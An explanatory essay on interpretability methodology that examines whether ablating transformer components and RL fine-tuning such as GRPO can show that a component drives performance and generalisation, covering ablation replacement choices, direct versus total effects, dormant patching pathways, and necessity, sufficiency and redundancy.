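# Can ablation and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning show that a model component drives performance and generalisation?

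## The claim, the two interventions and the argument that joins them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Researchers in the field often claim that one part, or component, drives an ability. For example, they might claim that a few attention heads make a language model good at arithmetic, or that one layer lets it handle problems unlike those in its training data. A component is anything a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a learned feature, a subset of the weights, or a direction in the space of activations (the numbers a network computes while it runs).

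Researchers use two interventions as evidence for these claims. In an ablation, the researcher replaces the component's output with a value that carries no information about the task, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and measures how far performance falls. Allen Newell borrowed the term from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, where it was hard to tell how much each engineered part contributed to the whole system. The other intervention is reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning, which scores answers sampled from the model and trains it to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the researcher lets this training change only the component, or traces the resulting change back to it, a rise in performance looks like evidence that the component matters.

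Claims about where a capability is located depend on this kind of inference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, researchers assign capabilities to attention heads by ablating subsets of heads and recording the change in performance. Claims that a developer has removed a capability also depend on it. Outside testing cannot settle those claims because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present.

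### Components of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind today's language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the first entry in a running sum, the residual stream, and there is one such sum for each token position. Every layer contains two modules, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each module computes a new vector from the current state of the sum and adds it back in. Barez and colleagues write the sum after layer $\ell$ as

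$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector, $h_{k-1}$ is the sum as it enters layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the same sum once the layer's attention output has gone in. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the sum into a score for every possible next token. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each module, which for any fixed input roughly amounts to reweighting the terms.)

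An attention module's term in the sum can be split further, because the module consists of several heads that work in parallel. The module is usually described as stacking the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix, which hides how separate the heads are. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is mathematically the same as running each head alone and adding up the outputs. A head moves information between positions. It computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, mixes vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

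An MLP, by contrast, works on one position at a time. It expands the stream into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and passes each through a nonlinear function. Each result is one neuron's activation, which scales that neuron's own output vector before it is added to the stream. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) notes that heads and single neurons both add vectors directly to the same stream, where every later layer can use them.

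This additive structure makes an ablation easy to carry out, because the researcher only has to change one term. The result is harder to interpret, because all later modules compute their outputs from the sum. Removing a term in layer 5 changes the input to every later module, so the final score reflects their altered outputs as well as the missing term.

Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so the neuron is not an obvious smallest unit, and researchers also look for learned features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, often a direction. Its activation must predict the presence of a concept, and changing it must change how the model's behaviour expresses that concept. In a standard example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream along which they can push a model towards or away from refusing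 requests. That direction may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

### Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a convenient example of RL fine-tuning because its central calculation fits on one line. The model produces a group of answers to the same question, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

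$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the model samples four answers to a maths problem and one of them is right. A checking program gives the right answer a reward of 1 and the others 0, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the right answer and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones. It also removes any gain from moving a token's probability past a set limit in a single step, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. In practice the groups of sampled answers are larger. *DeepSeekMath* samples 64 answers per question and scores them with a trained reward model.

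The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this scheme values an answer only relative to the other answers to the same prompt. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The scheme also rewards answers rather than parts of the network. Unless the researcher freezes some of the weights, the update can change all of them, so a better score afterwards does not by itself identify the component responsible.

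Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a fixed dataset of answers that people selected beforehand. *DeepSeekMath* describes the updates in supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with one formula, which adds up the weight changes that would make each token of an answer more likely, after multiplying each change by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO the answers come from the current model, and the coefficient can be large, small or negative. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore make an answer more likely even if the model would almost never have produced it, while GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already samples at least occasionally.

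That difference affects how to interpret a gain. *DeepSeekMath* reports that running GRPO on questions related to two English benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on the first and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the second. Accuracy also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark outside the RL training data. But when the model answered each question many times, the majority answer was right more often, while the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. The paper concludes that RL probably made correct answers come out more reliably and did not add to the model's basic abilities. This is one fairly small model from 2024, so it would be unwise to generalise much from it. If something similar happens elsewhere, the component responsible for the gain could be one that helps select among candidate answers, while different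 components do the mathematics.

### What "drives" can mean

The word "drives" can stand for at least five claims, which ask for progressively more:

1. The component affects the output.
2. The behaviour needs the component.
3. The component is enough for the behaviour.
4. The component's change explains the gain from training.
5. The component explains success on new tasks.

The claims are ordered by ambition, but a more ambitious claim does not always imply a less ambitious one. For example, if either of two components in a network can produce the behaviour alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

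Affecting the output is a very weak property, since a component can affect the output by making it worse. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), removing a few attention heads from the language model SmolLM3 raised its accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems from 70.40% to 83.50%, with gains of 1 to 2.5 points on three other tasks. Those heads clearly influence arithmetic but clearly aren't necessary for it.

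Most ablation studies test whether a component is necessary. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies heads that emerge during supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, describes its ablations as answering a "behavioral necessity question", namely how benchmark performance changes when the heads' contribution is removed.

A component can pass that test without being sufficient for the behaviour. In the sequence A B C A B, for example, the model should predict C. An induction head does this by attending to the token that followed the earlier B. It can find that token only because a head in a previous layer has already copied information about each token into the next position. Barez and colleagues report that, in a small two-layer model, the two kinds of head together are sufficient for the behaviour but the induction head alone is not.

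An explanation of a gain from training is a claim about the difference between the model before fine-tuning and the model after it. Both models might depend on an attention head that fine-tuning did not change. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) tests reliance and change separately. One experiment stops selected heads from attending to an empty reasoning block in the text, to test whether the original model relies on them. Another uses activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input or in another model, to find which heads carry the change that RL made.

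A component's importance on one dataset is weak evidence of its importance on a new task. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies heads with particular roles in logical deduction, such as selecting a rule. On synthetic logic problems, removing these heads harmed performance more than removing three times as many random ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, removing the heads for any single role did about as much harm as removing random heads. The heads may implement something peculiar to the synthetic problems, or MMLU questions may seldom require that kind of deduction, and the ablation scores are compatible with either explanation.

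### The argument

Put together, the two interventions are supposed to support the following argument.

1. Removing the component lowers performance.
2. The fall is neither general damage nor distorted by other components.
3. Fine-tuning produces its gain through the component.
4. Both results hold on new tasks.

Therefore, the component drives performance and generalisation.

The first premise is a measurement, and the measured effect can be large. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports that a model that wrote out its reasoning step by step solved 65.63% of problems, but solved none when the outputs of selected attention heads were set to zero.

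But removing a random set of heads from the same model cut its accuracy to 37.50%. Random removal therefore accounts for about 28 of the 65 points lost, and only the remaining 37.5 can count as evidence for the selected heads. The argument needs a separate premise to rule out this kind of general damage. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports that, in one group of models, removing random heads hurt the ability to learn from context about as much as removing the heads that supposedly read that context, and interprets this as a sign that the mechanism was spread over many heads. The premise must also rule out distortion by other components. They may compensate for part of the loss, so that the fall in performance understates the removed component's role, or they may malfunction on the unusual input that the ablation gives them, so that the fall overstates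 it.

The third premise concerns a different model from the first, or at least the same model at a different time, and "the component" can easily change meaning between them. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, ran RL on only half of a model's attention heads and tested the result both on data like the training data and on data that differed from it. This is close to what the third and fourth premises require, but they chose the heads by gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training loss responds to small changes in a head's weights. Their analysis shows that gradient norm gives the initial speed at which training those heads reduces the loss. It is little evidence of whether the model currently depends on them. Training could easily improve a head that matters little now, or fail to improve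 one that is already vital. Unless someone ablates the same heads that they train, the evidence for the first and third premises may concern different components, and the argument fails.

The word "through" in the third premise also needs care. If a model improves when training can change only one component, then changing that component is one way to produce the gain, but ordinary fine-tuning, which can change any part of the model, may produce it in another way.

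The fourth premise applies to both interventions. *DeepSeekMath* reports an improvement on a Chinese benchmark after RL, which is a case of generalisation, but only for the whole model, since nobody tied the improvement to a component. Even if someone trained one layer alone and found that the gain carried over to Chinese problems, the premise would still require an ablation of that layer on those problems, with the same controls for general damage as on the English ones.

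Each premise supports a different part of the conclusion, so if one fails, part of the conclusion can still hold. If the fall in performance is general damage, the ablation shows only that the component affects the output. If the third premise fails, the behaviour may well need the component, but nothing connects the component with what training added. If the fourth fails, the conclusion holds only for the tasks in the experiment. None of the four premises establishes that the component is enough for the behaviour. Fine-tuning a single layer leaves the rest of the network working, so an improvement is not evidence that the layer could perform the task alone.

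## What an ablation measures

A researcher tests the first premise, that removing the component lowers performance, by running the model twice on the same inputs, once intact and once with the component ablated. If $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on input $x$, then in causal inference notation the ablated model's output is $M(x \mid do(A=a))$, where $do(A=a)$ means that the researcher sets component $A$ to the value $a$, regardless of what $A$ would have computed. This differs from selecting inputs on which $A$ already equals $a$, since those inputs may be unusual in other ways too.

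The effect of the ablation is the difference in performance between the two runs:

$$\Delta = P\big(M \mid do(A=a)\big) - P(M)$$

where $P$ is some measure of performance, such as accuracy. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead use a loss that measures how far the ablated model's predicted probabilities are from those of the intact model. The intact model then scores zero by definition and every gap is zero or positive. A positive gap on this measure means that the predictions changed, and they may have changed for the better. The attention heads whose removal made SmolLM3 better at arithmetic would also produce a positive gap.

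The formula does not specify $a$, and researchers choose it in four main ways. In the table, $A(x)$ is the component's normal output on $x$, and $X'$ is an input drawn independently of the one the model is processing.

| Method | Replacement value | Counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | What if the component added nothing? |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | What if it always gave its average output? |
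| Resample ablation | $A(X')$ | What if it had processed a different input? |
| Optimal ablation | the constant $a^*$ that minimises the loss | How well could the model do if the component gave the same output on every input? |

Zero ablation deletes a term from the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral, so zero ablation is a less natural choice than it sounds.

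An invented example shows how much the choice of ablation method can matter. Suppose a head outputs 9 when a sentence's subject is singular and 11 when it is plural, and the two cases are equally common. The rest of the model turns the head's output $a$ into log-odds of $2(a-10)$ for "are" over "is", so the intact model gives "are" a probability of 88% after a plural subject and 12% after a singular one. All four methods remove all the information the head carried about the subject. But if the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the gap is about 9.6 under zero ablation, 0.76 under resampling and 0.33 under mean ablation. Optimal ablation also gives 0.33, because the best constant in this symmetric example is the mean.

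### Damage from unnatural activations

Li and Janson explain such differences by distinguishing two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that the component supplied about the input, while what they call spoofing inserts false information. Only deletion reflects the component's role. In the example, mean ablation leaves the model giving "is" and "are" similar probabilities, as it should when it has no information about the subject. Zero ablation makes it give "is" a probability close to 1 on every sentence, which is more extreme than any it gives in normal use and accounts for nearly all of the 9.6.

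A value can be unnatural without doing this kind of damage. The mean in the example is 10, which the head never outputs, yet it does the least damage of the replacements. Li and Janson note that a model's internal values nearly determine one another, so almost any intervention creates a combination that never occurred in training. The intervention is a problem if that combination disrupts later components. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that various common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in ways that trigger otherwise dormant behaviour, but it offers no principled method for telling which has happened. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such a method is hard to validate because nobody knows beforehand which interventions in a real network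 succeed for the right reason.

Natural values can also disrupt the model. When resampling gives the head in the example a 9 on a plural sentence, the 9 is an ordinary output for that head, but it makes the model confidently wrong. In real text the mismatch can be much broader. Li and Janson use a standard test called indirect object identification, in which a model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The test uses several sentence templates, so a resampled activation may come from a sentence with a different word at nearly every position. The ablated model then receives values that belong to the wrong words, as well as wrong information about the names.

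Counterfactual ablation avoids most of this by taking the replacement from a paired sentence that differs only in the names. But it needs hand-built pairs, which some tasks don't allow. For example, adding "not" to a sentence shifts every later word by one position. The replacement also still carries some information about the input, because the paired sentence resembles the original.

### Optimal ablation

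Li and Janson's own method looks for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X \mid do(A=a)),\, M(X)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss described above. In practice they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation always gives a smaller gap than zero, mean or resample ablation, or at most an equal one. Those three methods all insert a value that is independent of the input, either a fixed constant or one drawn at random, so each method's gap is the average of the gaps its possible constants produce. That average cannot be lower than the gap for the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. The optimal constant also carries no information about the input, so lost information cannot explain why another method's gap is larger. Li and Janson attribute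 all of the excess to spoofing.

They measured the gap for every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the optimal gap was 11.1% of the zero-ablation gap, 17.7% of the resampling gap and 33.0% of the mean-ablation gap. If their account is right, at least two thirds of the gap that each of these three common methods measured for a typical component was unrelated to the information the component supplied. The ranking of components also depended on the method. Optimal ablation ranked them much as counterfactual ablation did (a rank correlation of 0.907), while zero ablation's ranking was less similar to the counterfactual one (0.590).

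The ablation method also affects the results of circuit discovery, the search for a small subnetwork that can perform a task when everything outside it is ablated. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections left intact, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Part of this difference is guaranteed, because for any given circuit the best constants must do at least as well as means or random draws.

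Comparing automated search with circuits that earlier researchers worked out by hand is more informative. When Li and Janson scored circuits with optimal ablation, those found by search beat the hand-made ones by 29% on the indirect-object task and by 42% on a task about comparing years. When they used the other methods, search found circuits that were smaller than the hand-made ones and still had 70% to 85% lower loss. The hand-made circuits came from careful study of the mechanism, so Li and Janson think it more likely that the other methods penalised these circuits for spoofing than that the circuits missed most of what matters.

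Causal tracing studies factual recall by erasing the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restoring one component's original output and measuring how much of the correct answer's lost probability returns. The usual way to erase the subject is to add random noise to its tokens, but Li and Janson replaced them with a fitted constant. In GPT-2 XL, the best group of five consecutive attention layers restored 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, compared with 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, restored an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. The constant shows a larger difference between these groups of layers, but it is hard to say how much more accurate it is because nobody knows independently where the model stores these facts.

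Optimal ablation still has several problems. If a component always sends strong, specific information, there may be no neutral constant, and some spoofing remains even at the optimum. Li and Janson also concede that a fitted constant may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. The method measures how well the model could do without the component's information, which differs slightly from how much the model relies on that information now. A better replacement value also does not stop later components from changing their outputs in response.

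### Total and direct effects

An ordinary ablation lets later components respond to their altered inputs, and the resulting change in the output is the total effect. The direct effect is the part of the change that reaches the output without passing through any later component.

Suppose three components add to the score of the right answer. A contributes $a = 4$. B reads A's output and adds half of it, which is 2. C also reads A's output and adds $4 - 0.75a$, which is 1. A researcher who sets A to zero can either let B and C change in response or hold them at 2 and 1.

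| Run | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| A set to 0, B and C respond | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A set to 0, B and C frozen | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The total effect is a loss of 3 and the direct effect is a loss of 4. The difference comes from B, which loses another 2 without A's output, and from C, which gains 3. These numbers add up exactly because the example is linear, unlike real networks.

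To freeze B and C, the researcher saves their outputs from the intact run. In the second run, the researcher replaces A's output and overwrites B's and C's with the saved values, so only A's own term in the sum can change. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, freeze only the attention patterns downstream of an intervention. They count whatever part of the effect then disappears as having travelled through those patterns.

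The first premise is about how the model performs without the component, so it concerns the total effect. The direct effect includes only what the component itself writes to the output, and the two can differ greatly. For example, the head that supplies an induction head with information about previous tokens may have a large total effect and almost no direct effect, because its output is useful only to later heads.

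Papers do not always make clear which effect they report. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, use activation patching to decide which heads in a language model should keep the most computationally demanding form of attention. They describe patching as a swap that leaves all other components at their original values and measures a "direct effect". Li and Janson define it as a swap after which the model recomputes everything downstream, which measures a total effect. Anyone comparing numbers from two papers therefore has to check whether the later components were held fixed or recomputed.

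### Dormant pathways

Researchers also patch single directions in activation space, replacing the activation's value along the direction with the value from another input and leaving the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this patching can change the output through a normally inactive pathway.

They illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input. On input $x$, its three hidden units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second can affect it but is normally zero, so only the third carries the input to the output. On input 1, the hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the output is 1. We can then patch the direction that weights the first two units equally, replacing the value along it with the value from input 5.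 The hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes 5. The output changes as if this direction carried the input, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. This happens because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and patching along the shared direction transfers some of that difference to the second unit, which affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They trained one to make the model prefer the wrong name in the indirect-object task. The score is the percentage by which the patch reduces the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model usually prefers the wrong name.

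| Location | Learned direction | Only the part that later weights read | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, patching the learned direction has a large effect, but removing the part that no later weight reads eliminates most of that effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are unread and don't affect what it writes.

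Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that nothing keeps natural activations out of directions that later weights don't use, so a genuine representation can easily have an unused part. To show this, they apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the genuine carrier. Patching that unit from 5 into 1 gives 5, but patching only the part of it that the output uses gives 1.8, so the genuine direction seems to fail the test.

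The toy network in this counterexample can't show whether the test works. The figure of 1.8 comes from a direction vector shorter than length one, while Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length one. With the vector rescaled to length one, the patch gives 5 and the third unit passes, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the failure worse. But the misleading direction also passes, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer, and both the third unit and the misleading direction reduce to it.

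Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The learned MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name is significant even if it rarely flips the answer alone. That seems reasonable here, since the model favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. Wu and colleagues are more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair of prompts may encode only that one answer. The indirect-object experiment doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names and templates.

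The comparison with the whole MLP is harder to dismiss, and more recent work supports using it. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effect of patching a whole activation is the sum of the effects of patching its orthogonal parts. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the MLP, the remaining directions would have to contribute about −55 points to bring the effect from 46.7% down to −8%.

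Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most such excesses to the way researchers train the direction. The usual DAS training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so DAS finds directions whose effects the rest of the activation normally cancels. In fourteen models, they changed only the objective, making its target the effect of swapping the whole input, and this removed most of the excess found just before the output. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence about the model unless patching the whole activation has a comparable effect.

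Dormant pathways also weaken one defence of optimal ablation. Li and Janson doubt that a model would have many unused mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. But the pathways that Makelov and colleagues describe are a by-product of the geometry of the weights and use no extra capacity, so this argument doesn't rule them out. How often a fitted constant activates such a pathway is an open question.

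### When replacement methods agree and disagree

A fall in performance that appears under several replacement methods is less likely to be an artefact of one badly chosen value. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found similar falls under two methods when it ablated the top five heads it had identified for GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on that benchmark fell by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with means, a difference well within the variation between repeated samples of the data.

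Agreement between ablation methods is informative only if they insert different values. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation in seven language models. In five of them, the performance drops from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999), but the mean activations were so close to zero that the methods were nearly the same intervention. In GPT-2, where the means were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

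Ablation methods can also agree on which component matters most but disagree on how much it matters. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP ranked highest for factual recall in GPT-2 small whether the ablation used zeros, means or values from other inputs, but the size of the measured contrasts depended on the method. Agreement between methods also doesn't rule out an error they all share. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify backup heads, which take over when others fail, by ablating one head at a time. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the resulting ranking scored between 0.603 and 0.753 under four replacement rules. A ranking that accounted for the heads' dependence on one another scored at least 0.941 under all four.

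When zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all substantially reduce performance, the first premise is well supported for the tested inputs. On those inputs, the model does worse when the component's output stops varying with the input, even if the output is replaced with the most favourable constant. This is still a total effect, so it includes how later components responded to the ablation.

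Disagreement between ablation methods can also be informative, although the explanations need further tests. If performance falls sharply under zero ablation but only slightly under mean ablation, the model probably needs the component's typical output, as it would a fixed offset, but not the way that output varies between inputs. If performance falls sharply under resampling but only slightly under mean ablation, wrong values from the component can disrupt the model, but the model can manage without the component's information. In both cases the component affects the output, but the larger fall is poor evidence that the task needs what the component computes. Ablation can also inflate a score. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that the accuracy a model retained with only selected heads active was more variable under zero ablation, and suggests that a high score may partly reflect the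 removal of heads that had been interfering.

Many papers report only one or two ablation methods and never fit an optimal constant. For these papers, the smallest loss gap among the input-independent methods they tried is the safest to use, because the optimal gap cannot be larger.

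## Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

If ablating a component lowers performance even when the replacement value is chosen carefully, that is good evidence that the model was using the component. It does not show whether the component could produce the behaviour by itself, or whether the ablation harms this task in particular or most of what the model does.

To define these properties exactly, let $N$ be the set of components under study. For any subset $S$ of $N$, let $v(S)$ be 1 if the model shows the behaviour with the components in $S$ intact and the rest of $N$ ablated, and 0 if it does not. Everything outside $N$ runs as usual. The intact model shows the behaviour, so $v(N) = 1$.

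- Component A is **necessary** if $v(N \setminus \{A\}) = 0$: the behaviour fails when A alone is missing.
- A is **sufficient** if $v(\varnothing) = 0$ and $v(\{A\}) = 1$: the behaviour is absent when all of $N$ is ablated and returns when A alone is restored.
- The damage from ablating A is **specific** if the target behaviour suffers more than other behaviours do, and more than it suffers when the researcher ablates comparable components instead.

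Necessity, sufficiency and specificity all depend on the inputs, the replacement value and the measure of success. Sufficiency also depends heavily on the choice of $N$. If $N$ contains ten attention heads, a "sufficient" head can still use the rest of the network.

### Two toy models

Suppose a behaviour involves two components, A and B. In the OR model either one is enough to produce the behaviour, and in the AND model both are needed. In the table, 1 means a component works or the behaviour appears.

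| A | B | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every experiment on these models is a move from one row to another.

| Experiment | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | No change | Behaviour fails |
| Ablate A and B | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |
| Ablate both, then restore A | Behaviour returns | Behaviour stays absent |
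| Status of A | Sufficient, not necessary | Necessary, not sufficient |

In the OR model, the behaviour disappears only when A and B are both ablated, so someone who ablates one component at a time will wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. Ablating an unused component would also cause no drop, so the absence of a drop doesn't show that a component has no role. Ablating A and B together distinguishes the two cases, because ablating an unused component along with B would have no more effect than ablating B alone.

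Conversely, restoring a single component can miss one that is necessary but not sufficient. In the AND model, restoring A alone has no effect, just as restoring an idle component would have none. Joint ablation can't distinguish the OR model from the AND model, since the behaviour fails in both.

### Overdetermination and INUS conditions

In the OR case, which philosophers call overdetermination, an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to the theory of causation behind most ablation experiments. In David Lewis's 1973 account, one event depends causally on another if it would have happened with the other event and would not have happened without it. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so the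 shattering depends on neither. Lewis later noted that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Even on his view, then, a component may have a causal role when ablating it changes nothing.

Simultaneous rocks are rare, but *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* argues that redundancy is common in neural networks, where many neurons act at once and some have similar effects. Mueller describes two neurons, either of which can push a later neuron close to its ceiling. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that the probability of a right answer is

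$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(5a + 5b - 2)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the respective neuron works and 0 if not. The probability is 99.97% with both neurons, 95.3% with one and 11.9% with neither. Ablating either neuron costs less than 5 percentage points, while ablating both costs 88. A researcher who ignored effects below 5 points would miss both neurons.

J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) describes causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. Investigators may say that a short circuit caused a house fire, even though the fire also needed something flammable nearby and an overturned oil stove could have burned the house down instead. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

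The same structure occurs in a network that produces the behaviour if A and B both work, or if C works. Ablating A changes nothing, because C still works. Restoring A alone also changes nothing, because B is missing. A therefore fails both single-component tests. Its role appears only if the researcher ablates C, leaves B intact and then ablates A. The two kinds of head in the small induction model would be INUS conditions in any larger model that had another way to make the same prediction.

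Testing every combination is rarely practical. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, along with more varied data. Varied data can help because a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms may look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts about countries but behave differently on other text. Mueller also recommends injecting high activations into inactive components, as well as ablating active ones. Injection would find A in the OR model, where greedy search has no basis for picking either component first. In the AND model, injection would still miss A if B were off.

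Efficient search methods can make this problem worse. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues fit a linear regression to ablation results, which gives each head its own effect on accuracy and treats interactions between heads as noise. To find maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B, they ablated 100 random sets, each containing about 2% of the heads. On average, only about 0.04 sets would contain any given pair of heads. The method can find heads that are individually necessary, but it has practically no chance of finding an OR pair.

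### Claims that go beyond the experiment

Papers often blur these distinctions in their wording. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. They distinguished three levels of causal question: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a change would have altered the outcome on one particular input. They then compared the level each experiment reached with the level its wording implied. Roughly half of the claims could be read as asserting more than the experiment supported. A common example was describing a patching result as finding "the" circuit for a behaviour.

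This was a pilot study, and "half" is a rough figure. The annotators judged claims largely by their verbs, so "encodes" could count as a strong causal claim even when the writers meant it as ordinary shorthand. The result is better evidence that writers word their claims loosely than that their findings are false.

In one case study by Joshi and colleagues, a researcher patches a set of components, sees the behaviour change and calls the set "the mechanism". They reply that the intervention was sufficient to shift the output, but that other pathways might do the same and nothing shows the set to be necessary. "Sufficient" has a weaker sense here than in the definition above. In the AND model, changing A is sufficient to change the output, even though A is not sufficient for the behaviour.

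They also argue that necessity is a claim about individual inputs, which an average effect can't establish. For example, if an ablation lowers accuracy from 80% to 40%, the model needed the component on at least half of the problems it had been solving, but perhaps not on the others. This problem seems easier to fix in neural networks than in most sciences, because a researcher can run a network on the same input with and without a component and report the result for each input, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Mueller defends counterfactual methods on similar grounds, arguing that researchers have complete control over the network's internal values. Uniqueness is harder to establish, because showing that no other set of components would do requires testing the alternatives.

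### Necessary parts that do not perform the computation

A computer's power supply is necessary for every program the computer runs, but it performs none of their calculations. In a related problem that neurologists call diaschisis, damage to one part of the brain disrupts an intact part connected to it, so the lost function may have belonged to the intact part.

Bair and colleagues found a few "universal" attention heads, mostly in the first two layers, whose removal harms many abilities at once. Setting one such head in Llama-3.1-8B to zero lowered the model's score by 81.3 points on maths, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on general benchmarks. The maths score is the average of GSM8K and Arithmetic, a set of simple sums. Without this head, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and it answered every question on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, with the same function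 for checking whether a number is prime. Removing all five of the model's maths heads lowered the maths score by only about 50 points. Ranking heads by necessity alone would therefore put this universal head above all the maths heads.

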